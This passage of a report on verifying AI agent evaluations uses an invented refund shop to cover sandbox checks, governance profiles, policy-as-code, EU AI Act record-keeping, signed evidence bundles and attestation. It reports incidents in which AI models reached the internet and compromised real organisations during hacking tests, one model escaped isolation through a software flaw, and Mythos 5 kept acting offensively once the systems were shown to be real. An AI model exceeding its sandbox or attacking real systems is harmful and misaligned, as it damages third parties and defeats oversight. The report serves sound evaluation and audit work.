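Teams sometimes turn safeguards off to find out what a model can do without them. Anthropic chose between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for each test and noted which one it used. The choice matters a lot in cybersecurity, where Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on skills such as exploit development, while Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8. The Mythos 5 result is the relevant one for judging what might happen if someone got around the safeguards, but it would greatly overstate what an ordinary Fable 5 user can do.

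If the refund shop ran its 300 fraud attempts without its fraud filter, the zero successes are reassuring, because the live agent will also have the filter. But the 94% success rate on ordinary tasks may be too high. If the filter wrongly stopped 2% of honest customers, regardless of how hard their problems were, the rate would fall to about 92%. It would be more dangerous to test with the filter on and then release the agent in a phone app that someone forgot to connect to the filter.

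### When the declared environment is wrong

All the advice so far assumes that the shop knows what it set up, but it may not. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The models had been told in their prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the environment, which belonged to the outside testing company Irregular, was connected to the internet. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies. In September it added a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven test runs. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also got onto the internet and compromised outside organisations during Irregular's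 tests.

Digests would not have caught this. A reviewer could have confirmed that the prompt was the one Anthropic meant to use, but the prompt would still have been wrong about internet access. The sandbox image could have matched too, because what a sandbox can reach also depends on the network around it.

Confirming that the sandbox had no internet access required a test from inside it. Anthropic says that carefully validating all internet access paths before the evaluations would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Before the agent starts, a short program with the same permissions could try to contact several outside addresses from every machine the agent might reach during the exercise. If any attempt succeeds, "no internet access" is false and the test should not start. The harness can then record the result and time of the check beside the declared setting.

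That stored outcome would also have made the later investigation easier, because a connection check on file for every run would have let investigators simply look up the exposed ones. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts with an AI agent, and the search missed a set of runs that had also had internet access, including the fourth incident. Reading a sample of transcripts is a poor substitute for that record. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, so someone who read 1,000 at random would have had less than a 10% chance of seeing one.

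One check at the start of a project isn't enough either. Irregular had given a fictional company a name that turned out to match a real web domain. It now plans to recheck its scenarios before each run because people constantly register new domains, which can make a sandbox riskier even if none of its files change. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) likewise asks outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation and, by default, to block all outside connections except to the model's own service. Irregular argues that some tests need internet access to be realistic. Those tests need the same check, with a list of permitted addresses instead of a ban.

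A check that finds no problems doesn't prove that a sandbox is sealed. In a separate case that July, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw that a simple connection test would probably have missed. Monitoring the network during the run gives some protection against such escapes.

The false statement in the prompt also made the results harder to interpret. In July Anthropic considered the incidents more an operational failure than a model failure, largely because the models' written reasoning treated the real systems as simulated. By September it had decided this reasoning was biased. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The original result alone was not enough to tell whether a model was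 misinformed or reckless. Anthropic now recommends telling a model "You should not access the internet" instead of telling it that it has no access. The instruction remains valid even if the network is misconfigured.

### When are two versions the same agent?

Once the shop has a full parts list for version 1.4, it can compare that list with the one for version 1.5. The simplest rule is to require every digest to match, which software can check in seconds. Under a strict version of that rule, correcting a spelling mistake in a code comment would make the agent "different", so the shop would rarely have a test result for the agent it was running. An agent can also change and still pass. A customer's digests would have matched throughout Anthropic's infrastructure bugs, because the customer had no digest for the faulty part.

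The shop could instead compare only the parts that matter, ignoring code comments but not the refund rules. This is closer to how engineers think, but someone has to decide what matters before seeing its effect. Ge and colleagues treat the whole implementation as the agent because its behaviour emerges from the way the parts interact, which makes it risky to dismiss any of them in advance. In one of the Anthropic incidents, Mythos 5's written reasoning cited the 2026 date on the computers as proof that the environment was staged. Few people would have put the system clock on a list of parts that matter. (The later finding of biased reasoning leaves some doubt about how much the date really influenced the model.)

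The shop ultimately cares about behaviour, so it could run both versions on the same tests and call them the same if they do equally well. This rule can catch a change in a part that nobody thought to list. However, the shop has to do the retesting it hoped to avoid, and it needs more tests than one might expect. Suppose both versions have a true success rate of 94% and each attempts 500 independently drawn tasks. The standard error of the difference between their scores is √(2 × 0.94 × 0.06 / 500), or about 1.5 percentage points, so chance will produce a gap of more than 2.9 points about one time in twenty. To narrow that margin to one point, the shop would need about 4,300 tasks per version. Using the same tasks for both versions usually reduces the number, but finding no difference in a small test is weak evidence that the versions perform equally well.

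Rare failures are even harder to detect. Two versions could each resist all 300 fraud attempts in the test set, yet one could still fail against a trick the set doesn't include. Two versions can also get the same score but behave differently, for example if version 1.5 fixes ten late-parcel tasks and breaks ten others.

None of these rules works for every purpose, so the shop can ask whether the two versions are the same for a particular claim. If the refund tool's code rejects any payment above 50 euros, the claim that no single refund exceeds 50 euros depends on that code and on the agent having no other way to pay. A new greeting changes neither, so versions 1.4 and 1.5 are the same agent for that claim. They may not be the same for the claim that the agent explains refunds clearly, because the customer reads the greeting and it may affect what the model writes next.

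## How a result is tied to a use, a risk, a rule and a person

Someone has to write a claim down before anyone can ask whether two versions are the same for that claim. The shop's evaluation record has no place for it. It belongs in governance metadata, the fields that tie a result to an intended use, a risk level, a rule, a policy version and a responsible person.

### A profile for the refund agent

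*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) includes a short example of a "governance profile" for an agent that assesses creditworthiness. The profile gives the use case, the degree of autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, the region, whether a person oversees the agent, and whether the agent takes consequential actions. The team gives the profile to ProofAgent Harness, an open-source test harness, which attaches it to the results and also uses it to calculate a readiness score, the ProofAgent Index.

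Bousetouane calls the printed profile simplified. It has no owner, approver, policy version, pass mark or expiry date, although the paper counts ownership and approval as part of governance. The invented shop could keep the published fields and add the missing ones:

```yaml
agent_governance_profile:
  name: "Refund agent 1.4"
  fail_on: block
  intake:
    use_case: customer_refunds
    autonomy_level: L3
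    data_sensitivity: pii
    region: eu
    human_oversight: true
    takes_consequential_actions: true

shop_fields:
  intended_use: "Refunds up to 50 euros, English web chat"
  risk_tier: moderate
  policy_version: "2.1.0"
  controls:
    - id: FRAUD-01
      metric: refund-fraud
      threshold: 0.01
      direction: at_most
    - id: TASK-01
      metric: ordinary-tasks
      threshold: 0.95
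      direction: at_least
  owner: "Head of customer service"
  approver: null
  expires_on: "2026-12-10"
```

The approver is `null` because nobody has approved version 1.4 yet.

*Intended use* is the job the company wants the agent to do, including for whom and in what setting. `customer_refunds` is only a category that helps software sort agents. The full sentence describing the intended use is needed to rule out the untested Polish telephone service.

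*Degree of autonomy* is how much the agent may do before a person has to act. A level such as L3 means little unless the profile also names the scale, because two companies can number their levels differently. A description such as "may pay up to 50 euros without asking" is longer but clearer.

*Data sensitivity* should describe the most sensitive data the agent can reach or receive, not just the data it needs. The shop entered `pii` (personally identifiable information), thinking of names and addresses. But a customer who tells the agent that a face cream caused a skin reaction has given it health data, which EU law protects more strictly.

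*Region* helps determine which laws apply, and it may need more than one value. For example, the shop's customers may live in the EU while Example Lab runs Model X on servers elsewhere.

*Human oversight* is hard to answer with true or false. At the shop, staff decide every refund above 50 euros and the agent pays smaller ones alone, so either answer is partly wrong. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, sort an agent's actions into three modes: the agent waits for a person's approval, acts and queues the case for review, or acts freely while people check a sample. The shop could record approval for large refunds and sampling for small ones.

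*Risk tier* is the level of risk that the company assigns to a use. The tier determines which controls (checks that the policy requires before release) apply to that use. Where possible, software should work out the tier from the other fields, because a team in a hurry has a reason to pick the tier with the fewest controls.

A *control identifier* is a fixed name, such as FRAUD-01, that connects a requirement in the policy to the test meant to satisfy it. It stops being useful if someone later gives the same name to a different test. The *policy version* shows which edition of the rules applied. If version 2.0 of the shop's policy allowed a fraud rate of up to 2% and version 2.1 allows only 1%, a result of 1.5% passes under version 2.0 but fails under version 2.1.

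A *threshold* is a pass mark. The shop's threshold of 0.01 is ambiguous even with its direction recorded. If it applies to the observed score, the agent can give in to fraud three times in 300 attempts and still pass. If the shop wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, one successful fraud in those 300 attempts is enough for the agent to fail.

The *owner* is responsible for the agent while it is in use, and the *approver* is the person who accepted the evidence for this release. They should be different people. The shop should add names to the job titles in its profile. Titles stay valid when staff change, but an auditor a year later will also need to know who held each job at the time of the release.

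The *expiry date* is the last day anyone may rely on the approval without reviewing it again. The shop set it six months after the 10 June test. Six months is an upper limit, because Example Lab could change Model X as soon as next week.

### Policy Cards

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a format for the rules, including those for the agent's conduct after release. A Policy Card is a versioned, machine-readable file that sets out what one deployed agent must and must not do. Its ten sections include the card's owner and version, the setting and jurisdictions, the rules for actions, the logs to keep, the performance targets, and links to frameworks such as the EU AI Act.

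Each rule names an actor, an action, an object, a condition and an effect, which must be allow, deny or escalate to a person. In one example card, a bank's payments agent may pay up to 2,000 to someone the customer has paid before, provided the bank has verified the customer and several risk checks pass. The agent must escalate in cases such as a risk score of 0.7 or more, or a payment of at least 1,000 to a new payee. It must refuse if the customer has not passed the identity check or there is a sanctions match.

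Rules in this form make gaps easier to find. Under the three payment rules that Mavračić prints, a low-risk payment of 5,000 to a familiar payee is too large to allow but does not trigger escalation or refusal. A payment of 500 to a new payee falls into a similar gap. Mavračić prints only a selection of the card's rules, so others may cover these cases. If none does, the outcome depends on the default setting of the software that enforces the card.

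The cards also provide for exceptions, each with a named approver, a reason and a time limit. In an example for clinical triage, an override for remote clinics lasts 12 hours and needs two people's approval. The shop could use the same fields if the head of customer service wanted to release version 1.4 even though it scored 94%, below the 95% pass mark. The pass mark would stay at 95%, and an auditor would find the exception on record.

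Mavračić also supplies a validator, a program that checks cards for mistakes. It rejects a card whose end date comes before its start date, for example. A less helpful rule requires every card to contain at least one link to each framework in its list, including the EU AI Act. The shop would have to enter a clause of the Act even if its lawyers had concluded that the clause didn't apply.

### Turning a written duty into a check

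Policy-as-code means writing a policy as a program that compares fields. A policy engine runs the program and returns a decision. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) lists questions that suit this method, such as whether there is a named owner, whether the model is on an approved list, and whether anyone recorded a human review.

Suppose the invented shop's policy forbids release unless this version has met the fraud limit under the current policy and someone other than the owner has approved it. In Rego, the language of a widely used engine called Open Policy Agent, that could become:

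```rego
package release

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.record.agent_version == input.candidate.agent_version
    input.profile.policy_version == data.policy.version
    is_number(input.record.fraud_rate)
    input.record.fraud_rate <= data.policy.max_fraud_rate
    is_string(input.profile.approver)
    input.profile.approver != input.profile.owner
}
```

The engine allows the release only if every line inside the braces holds. The two lines that check for a number and for text are needed because Rego treats `null` as smaller than any number and different from any name. Without them, a test with no score would pass the 1% limit, and a profile with no approver would pass the rule that the approver must not be the owner.

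The engine can compare only the fields it receives. *Agentic process evidence* points out that the engine doesn't create these fields and can't determine whether a change to a program meets a requirement written in prose. The necessary fields are often missing. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde's *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of 44 studies, cites an analysis of 85 open-source projects that used tools for fairness, privacy or explaining a model's output. The projects' developers mostly logged ordinary technical measures and rarely kept fairness results or privacy settings.

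*Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) addresses the missing fields by producing evidence during model training. It adds 16 properties for AI to OSCAL, a format that cybersecurity teams already use for compliance records, and tests the approach on a credit-scoring model and a medical-imaging system. The refund shop couldn't produce evidence this way for Model X because it didn't train the model.

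In *Audit-as-code*, Muhammad, Yow and Alsenan (2026) build a complete release check. A policy file sets the minimum scores for each risk tier and lists blockers, such as leaked personal data, that stop a release whatever the scores. Software collects the evidence in a fixed format, and a gate returns pass, warn or block, with advice on what to fix. The policy file is versioned like code, so a reviewer can see if someone has raised a limit from 1% to 2%. Muhammad and colleagues describe the software as a proof of concept that a company would have to adapt.

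Paul and Nandy do something similar for the EU AI Act, with 43 checks. Their hardest problem is that many of the Act's duties have no numbers. Article 15, for instance, asks for "appropriate levels" of robustness. Their framework calculates a pass mark *T*, the share of attacks a system must resist:

*T* = max(*F*, *B* − *d*)

Here *F* is a floor from a published benchmark or standard, *B* is the level the provider claimed in its documentation, and *d* is the largest drop the company will tolerate. With a floor of 85%, a claim of 95% and a tolerated drop of three points, the system has to resist 92% of attacks. The software stores all three numbers with their sources, so an assessor can dispute them.

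A provider that claims less gets an easier test, down to the floor, so whoever chooses the floor decides how easy the test can get. The framework also checks that *T* is no lower than *F*, but the formula already guarantees this, so the check can only catch a mark that someone entered by hand. The paper also mixes up the direction of the threshold when it reports that attack success rates of 23% and 8% "exceeded" the pass mark, which is a minimum for resistance. Paul and Nandy presumably mean that the system resisted too few attacks.

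Paul and Nandy tried the framework on two companies' systems, a high-risk advisory chatbot and a generator of marketing copy. It found all 12 problems that lawyers and engineers had found by hand. For the chatbot, it cut the work from 72 hours to 18, 14 of which people spent reviewing the failures it had flagged. These results are decent support for the claim that software can speed up evidence gathering. The trial didn't test whether the 43 checks express the law correctly because, as Paul and Nandy acknowledge, they counted failures against their own reading of the Act.

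Even trials like this are less common than one might hope. Nirujan and colleagues found that many studies propose designs or prototypes and fewer evaluate them in realistic production settings. (The two people who screened the studies often disagreed about which ones belonged in the review, so that balance may partly reflect their choices.)

### What companies have to record and keep

The law requires some companies to do parts of this record-keeping. But the rules cover different things, and a company can comply with several of them without having a record of how a particular agent behaved.

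| Rule or standard | What it concerns | What it asks for | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 11, 12, 18 and 19 and Annex IV | High-risk AI systems, which can be agents | Technical documentation and operating logs | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Model report in the EU code of practice | The most capable general-purpose models | An account of the model's risks for the EU's AI Office | Voluntary |
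| California's SB 53 | Frontier models and their developers | A published report on each new model | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier models and their developers | Similar to California's law | Start date of 1 January 2027 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations | Procedures for managing AI | Voluntary |
| AIUC-1 | Agents | Safeguards and tests, with an independent audit | Voluntary |

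The AI Act's documentation duties fit the refund agent's files well, but they probably don't apply to the shop because they cover only high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. Paying refunds is not on that list. But if the shop later let the agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, the agent might be assessing credit. The shop's legal position could then change even if the model stayed the same, and an accurate intended-use field could help the reviewer notice.

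According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, the provider of a system the Act covers must write the technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. The Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the required contents, which include the system's intended purpose, the provider's name, the system's version and how it relates to earlier ones, and the versions of relevant software. They also include test logs, and test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons".

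Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor how it operates (the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page reproduces the text). The shop's 800 test transcripts, however complete, would not meet this duty because it concerns logs of the live system.

The Act also requires companies to keep some of these files much longer than others. Under Article 18, providers keep the technical documentation for ten years after release, and *Article 11*, an online guide to preparing that documentation, advises keeping every version. Under Article 19, providers keep the operating logs in their control for at least six months. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished company guide to Article 12, gives the same minimum for deployers, the companies that use a system. An auditor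 who came a year after an incident might therefore find the technical documentation but no log of what the agent did, unless another law required the company to keep the log longer.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, and Paul and Nandy wrote with that deadline in mind. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, sets the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. It lists late technical standards and national authorities that were not yet in place among the reasons for the delay.

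The amendment also makes a system's history matter more. A type of high-risk system lawfully on the market before the relevant date can stay there without new duties until the provider significantly changes its design. A company relying on this will need proof of when it first released the system and a record of the changes since.

The rules for models would affect Example Lab more than the shop. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most capable models send the AI Office a report before release, explaining the risks they found and why they consider them acceptable. Such codes have "limited legal effect", according to the text on EUR-Lex, and following one doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance. California's SB 53, as enacted in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to publish a report with each new model. The largest developers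 must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role outside evaluators played. The shop could keep such a report on Model X with its own evidence, but the report wouldn't cover the refund tool or the shop's instructions.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, applies to the organisation. Mavračić compares it to the ISO standards for managing quality and information security. A certificate would show that the shop has procedures for planning and reviewing its use of AI, but not that version 1.4 passed any test. AIUC-1 is closer to what the shop's reviewer needs because it covers agents, in areas such as security, reliability and accountability. Credo AI, a governance software vendor, called AIUC-1 the world's first AI agent standard when it added the standard to its product in September 2026. Certification would still depend on what the auditor tested.

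### Does passing a control mean the duty is met?

A pass on FRAUD-01 means the shop has met the duty behind it only if someone translated the rule correctly, the test measures what the rule protects, and the tested use matches the real use.

Paul and Nandy found an error in an earlier version of their own work, which treated Article 11 as if it required documentation of every item of training data. The Act requires a general description, and when a company uses someone else's model, the model's developer has to publish the summary of its training data. A company could therefore have failed the old check for lacking a document that the law didn't require it to produce. BAUER GROUP makes a similar mistake with Article 12. Its guide lists the period of each use and the reference database searched as minimum contents for logs in general, but the Act requires them only for certain biometric systems,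 not for a refund agent, which doesn't search that kind of database.

People can also apply a correct check to the wrong system. Paul and Nandy classify the marketing generator as limited-risk, yet three of their four findings about it fall under articles that apply only to high-risk systems.

These errors all require too much, so the people who have to comply will probably complain, but an error that requires too little is harder to spot. The bank's Policy Card is linked to the AI Act and sets a 90-day retention period for logs. That may be enough for a payments agent outside the high-risk list, but it would be about half the legal minimum for a high-risk system. The validator would accept 90 days in either case, because it only checks that the retention period is at least as long as the 14 days between reviews.

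A duty stated in numbers can still be ambiguous. In the chatbot trial, staff had checked 50 of 12,000 daily answers, which was far too few under the framework to detect a 5% drop in quality with 95% confidence. If "detect" means seeing at least one bad answer when 5% are bad, 59 answers would be enough, so staff were only nine short. If it means estimating the share of bad answers to within five percentage points, they needed about 385.

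A correctly translated rule can still lead to a test of the wrong thing. The marketing generator's safety filter blocked 99.2% of overtly harmful text. Paul and Nandy then tried 150 prompts designed to produce claims that were technically true but deceptive, and the filter let 34% of them through. If the duty is to avoid misleading customers, the 99.2% figure is very little evidence of whether the company has met it.

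Logs can have the same weakness. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough when people and AI work together. Many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what, which these logs don't record. At the invented shop, a log might show that an employee approved a 400-euro refund, and that would satisfy a control that looks for a recorded approval. The log wouldn't show whether the employee had read the conversation or had assumed that the agent's request meant everything was in order.

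The real use can also drift from the tested one. The advisory chatbot looked up answers in a collection of 84,000 documents, which the company rebuilt every week. Over six weeks and three rebuilds, its rate of made-up answers on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%, or from 16 questions to about 35. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The model had not changed, and nobody had reassessed the system. A pass from before the rebuilds could have been genuine, but it applied to a chatbot with different documents.

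Supporters of policy-as-code can fairly reply that manual review has all these faults too. A reviewer with a paper checklist may misread Article 11 in the same way, and nobody can detect the mistake from the ticked box. A coded check can be inspected, and correcting it once fixes it for every later release. The cases above partly support this. Paul and Nandy found and corrected their own error, and anyone who reads the bank's three printed rules can look for payments they don't cover.

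But in practice, people will inspect a check only if they have the knowledge and a reason to look. Nirujan and colleagues report that companies find it hard to decide who should define, validate and maintain these rules. Mavračić would have compliance specialists write the card, so that engineers can make the agent conform to it without having to interpret the law. That division of work is sensible, but it could let mistakes through. A compliance specialist may not know that the agent can hand out store credit, and an engineer who does know may assume that the specialist left it out of FRAUD-01 on purpose.

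A row of passes may also discourage people from checking further, and Paul and Nandy name misplaced confidence as the main risk of their framework. The shop can reduce that risk by keeping the test result separate from the judgment about the duty. Software can record that version 1.4 met FRAUD-01 under policy 2.1.0. A named person should then sign a statement that this is enough to meet the duty, and give reasons that an auditor can challenge.

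## Evidence bundles and what a signature proves

An evidence bundle is the set of evaluation records, transcripts, attestations and approvals that a company presents for one release. The signed judgment that a passed control is enough to meet a duty goes in too, so that an auditor can read it beside the results it relies on. For version 1.4 of the invented refund agent, the bundle would contain:

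- the parts list, with digests where the shop can compute them
- the governance profile and the text of policy 2.1.0
- the evaluation records for the 500 ordinary tasks and the 300 fraud attempts
- the 800 transcripts and the results of the sandbox's connection checks
- the attestations
- the approvals and any exceptions, with reasons
- a list of every test run, including the ones the team discarded

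An index lists the digest of each file. If someone swaps a transcript, its digest no longer matches the index, and if they edit the index to hide the swap, the index's own digest changes. Signing the index therefore makes a change to any file in the bundle detectable, but it can't reveal a file the shop left out.

The open-source tool Assay turns agent logs and imported test results into bundles that the recipient can verify offline. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a similar bundle for each grant application that a language model helps to score.

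### Signing the fraud record

JSON allows software to write the same record in different ways. For example, `{"score": 0.0, "lower_is_better": true}` and `{"lower_is_better":true,"score":0}` mean the same thing but have different digests. The shop's software therefore puts the record in canonical form, which has fixed rules for field order, spacing and number format, before computing the digest. If another program later saves the record with different spacing, a reviewer can restore the canonical form and get the same digest.

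These rules can remove something that matters. Bicakci's rules for grant applications strip hidden text, which might contain instructions to the model, so the bundle includes digests of both the original and cleaned files.

The software then writes a statement in the format of in-toto, the 2019 framework. The digests below are invented and truncated, and the two type fields would normally hold web addresses.

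```json
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
  "subject": [{
    "name": "refund-agent-1.4-parts.json",
    "digest": {"sha256": "c07d..."}
  }],
  "predicateType": "Example Shop test result v1",
  "predicate": {
    "record": {
      "name": "refund-fraud.json",
      "digest": {"sha256": "e51a..."}
    },
    "control": "FRAUD-01",
    "policy_version": "2.1.0",
    "result": "PASSED"
  }
}
```

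The *subject* is what the statement is about, here the parts list for version 1.4. The *predicate* is what the signer claims about the subject, here that the agent passed FRAUD-01. The digest of the full record lets a reader find the evidence.

in-toto also offers predicate types that its maintainers have vetted for common uses. The in-toto type for test results has fields for the overall result, the configuration, a link, and the names of the tests that passed, failed or gave warnings. It has no field meant for a full evaluation record, so the shop defined its own type. The drawback is that other companies' software won't understand that type until someone adds support for it.

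An envelope around the statement identifies the *signer* and holds the signature. Companies often struggle to keep private signing keys safe, because staff lose them or attackers steal them. Sigstore, a free signing service, removes the need to store a key. An employee or a test server logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that ties the account to a new key. The software then signs the statement and deletes the private key.

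Finally, the software records the signature and certificate in a public, append-only log. The log's operator can add entries but can't alter old ones without monitors being able to detect it. The time of the entry shows that the signature existed before the certificate expired, so a reviewer can still check the signature a year later. The entry needs only digests, so the wording of the fraud attempts stays private.

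SLSA is a security framework for software builds. It uses in-toto's format for statements about which source code and build process produced a file, and it sets levels for how well protected the build was. The shop could use it to show that the agent's control code came from the reviewed source and not from an engineer's laptop. SLSA's *verification summary* is a signed statement that someone has checked a file and found it meets a certain level. A buyer can rely on the summary without reading the evidence behind it, but then has to trust whoever checked the file.

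Signed test results are still unusual. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), none of the hosted evaluation services from Amazon, OpenAI and Google signed their results. If the shop used one of these services, it could sign the results it received, but a reader would have to trust the shop that they came from the service.

### Hash-chained logs

A signature on a finished log doesn't protect the entries while the test is still running. A hash chain gives some protection by including in each entry the digest of the one before:

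*h*ᵢ = *H*(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *e*ᵢ is the content of entry *i*, *h*ᵢ is its digest and *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256. If someone alters entry 120 of 300, its digest no longer matches the copy in entry 121. Updating that copy changes the digest of entry 121, which breaks the link to entry 122, and so on to the end.

A computer can recompute 180 digests in less than a second, so anyone who controls the whole file can rebuild the chain. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tests a chain whose digests also depend on a secret key. The trials covered edited, deleted and reordered entries and two kinds of forgery, and the software detected all 500 attempts, as expected mathematically when the attacker lacks the key. The result gives an outside auditor little assurance if the shop holds the key, because the shop could still rebuild the chain.

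The end of the chain is the easiest part to attack. *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that the last entry often contains the final verdict, and no later entry holds its digest. Someone can also cut off the last 50 entries and leave a shorter chain that passes every check. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026), an article about an open-source logging tool for agents, describes the usual remedy, in which a witness outside the operator's control regularly stores the number of entries and the latest digest. A witness that the operator runs may be enough for the operator's own purposes, but it gives customers no proof that the log is intact.

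### Protected hardware

Even when the files are signed and chained, the reader must still trust the shop about which model and test code produced them. Hardware attestation can replace part of that trust. Some computers can run a program in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that even the machine's operator can't read or change. The hardware computes digests of what it loads there and signs them with a key that the operator can't extract.

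*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses such an environment for cases where a developer won't hand over its model and an auditor won't hand over the test questions. The environment starts from a published program and creates a pair of keys. Both parties check the hardware's signed proof of this, then encrypt their material so that only the environment can open it. The environment records the digests of the model, the test code and the test data, runs the test, and publishes the result with a signed statement linking it to those digests. Customers can later use the model in a similar environment, which shuts down if the model's digest doesn't match the audited model's.

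(The paper's printed pseudocode gives the signing step only the digests, not the result. Anyone who builds from it should add the result, or the published score will be unsigned.)

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. It used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, XSum (which tests summarising) and ToxicChat (which tests whether a model can be provoked into toxic replies). The researchers compressed the model's weights to four bits each so that it would fit into memory.

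| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | MMLU accuracy | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected environment, compressed model | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| Ordinary processor, compressed model | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| Graphics processor (GPU), uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

At the paper's prices, the protected environment cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. The paper's figure of 21.7 times is the ratio for the ordinary processor. The sums are still small. If the shop's 300 fraud conversations used 3,000 tokens each, they would cost about $52 instead of $1. Speed is the bigger problem, because a single environment would need nearly six days to process them. Schnabl and colleagues expect protected GPUs to bring the extra cost down to about five times.

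Running the compressed model in the protected environment seems to have had little effect on accuracy, since it did about as well outside. The lower scores probably come from the compression and a different limit on text length. The protocol can prove that the compressed copy came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. Everyone also has to trust the hardware vendor, in this case Amazon.

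An agent is harder to attest than a model that answers single questions. Example Lab would have to run Model X in protected hardware. The simulated customer, the judge model and the copy of the shop's systems would need protection too, or the reader would have to take the shop's word for what they did. *KNOX* (2026) has the hardware sign every step of an agent's run, including each model call, as well as the final score. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) ties an agent's outcome to a signed state of the machine, but its trial used a placeholder instead of the model's actual digest. An outsider also couldn't confirm the outcome by rerunning the model, because it may give a different answer to the same input.

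### What each check establishes

| Successful check | What it establishes | What the reader still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The digest matches | This is the same file that the digest came from | The source of the digest |
| The signature is valid | The holder of this key signed this exact statement, and nobody has changed it since | The link between the key and the named signer |
| The signature is in the public log | The signature existed by the logged time | The log's operator and monitors |
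| The hash chain is intact | The entries fit together in this order | Everyone able to rebuild the chain |
| The chain matches a witness's copy | Nobody has changed or removed the entries the witness covered | The witness |
| The hardware attestation is valid | A protected environment loaded this model, code and data and produced this result | The hardware vendor |

None of these checks shows that the test was good. Bicakci notes that a flawed scoring guide, applied consistently, still produces valid attestations. If the shop's harness counted refunds but not store credit, protected hardware would sign the count of zero even if the agent had issued store credit.

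The checks also don't show that the signer measured honestly. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a digest in a public log supports the claim that a file existed and hasn't changed, but doesn't prove that its contents are true. Made-up results can be hard to spot by eye. In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) print two plausible but fabricated tables of test scores and ask readers which one is real. Protected hardware makes it much harder to invent a score, but whoever supplies the test can still choose easy tasks.

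Nor does any of the checks show that the bundle includes every run.

### The best of twenty runs

Suppose the refund agent's true success rate on ordinary tasks is 94%, just below the 95% pass mark. The team runs the 500-task test twenty times without changing anything and signs only the best run. If each run behaves like a fresh sample of tasks, the standard deviation of the score is √(0.94 × 0.06 / 500), or about 1.1 percentage points. A single run then has about a 20% chance of reaching 95%. The chance that at least one of the twenty reaches 95% is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%, and the best run will score about 96% on average.

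The signed 96% would pass every check in the table. Adding a margin of error wouldn't help, because the usual 95% interval for 480 successes in 500 tasks runs from about 94.3% to 97.7%, which excludes the true rate. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns against choosing the best system on a test set and then reporting its interval without accounting for that choice.

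The team may not have meant to deceive anyone. It might have adjusted the agent's instructions between runs and thought of the first nineteen as debugging. Marking runs as debugging or final, as the International Network's guidance advises, helps only if the team does it before seeing the scores.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented a similar practice on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between two anonymous answers. It found that some companies were testing several unreleased variants in private and could choose to publish only the best one's score. It identified 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4.

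Singh and colleagues and Arena disagree about how much this helps. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. (A summary box in the paper gives about 100 points for ten variants, which doesn't fit the main text.) They also entered the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between the two entries. Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores and that the margins of error for the two entries overlapped. It estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive.

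Both sides have a stake in the dispute, and several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The two estimates also seem to measure different things. Arena's 11 points are mostly luck, while the 50 points include real differences between variants, and a company may reasonably release its best variant. Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private variants' final scores, so their paper is good evidence that companies could choose from many results, but it doesn't show how much the choice raised Meta's published score.

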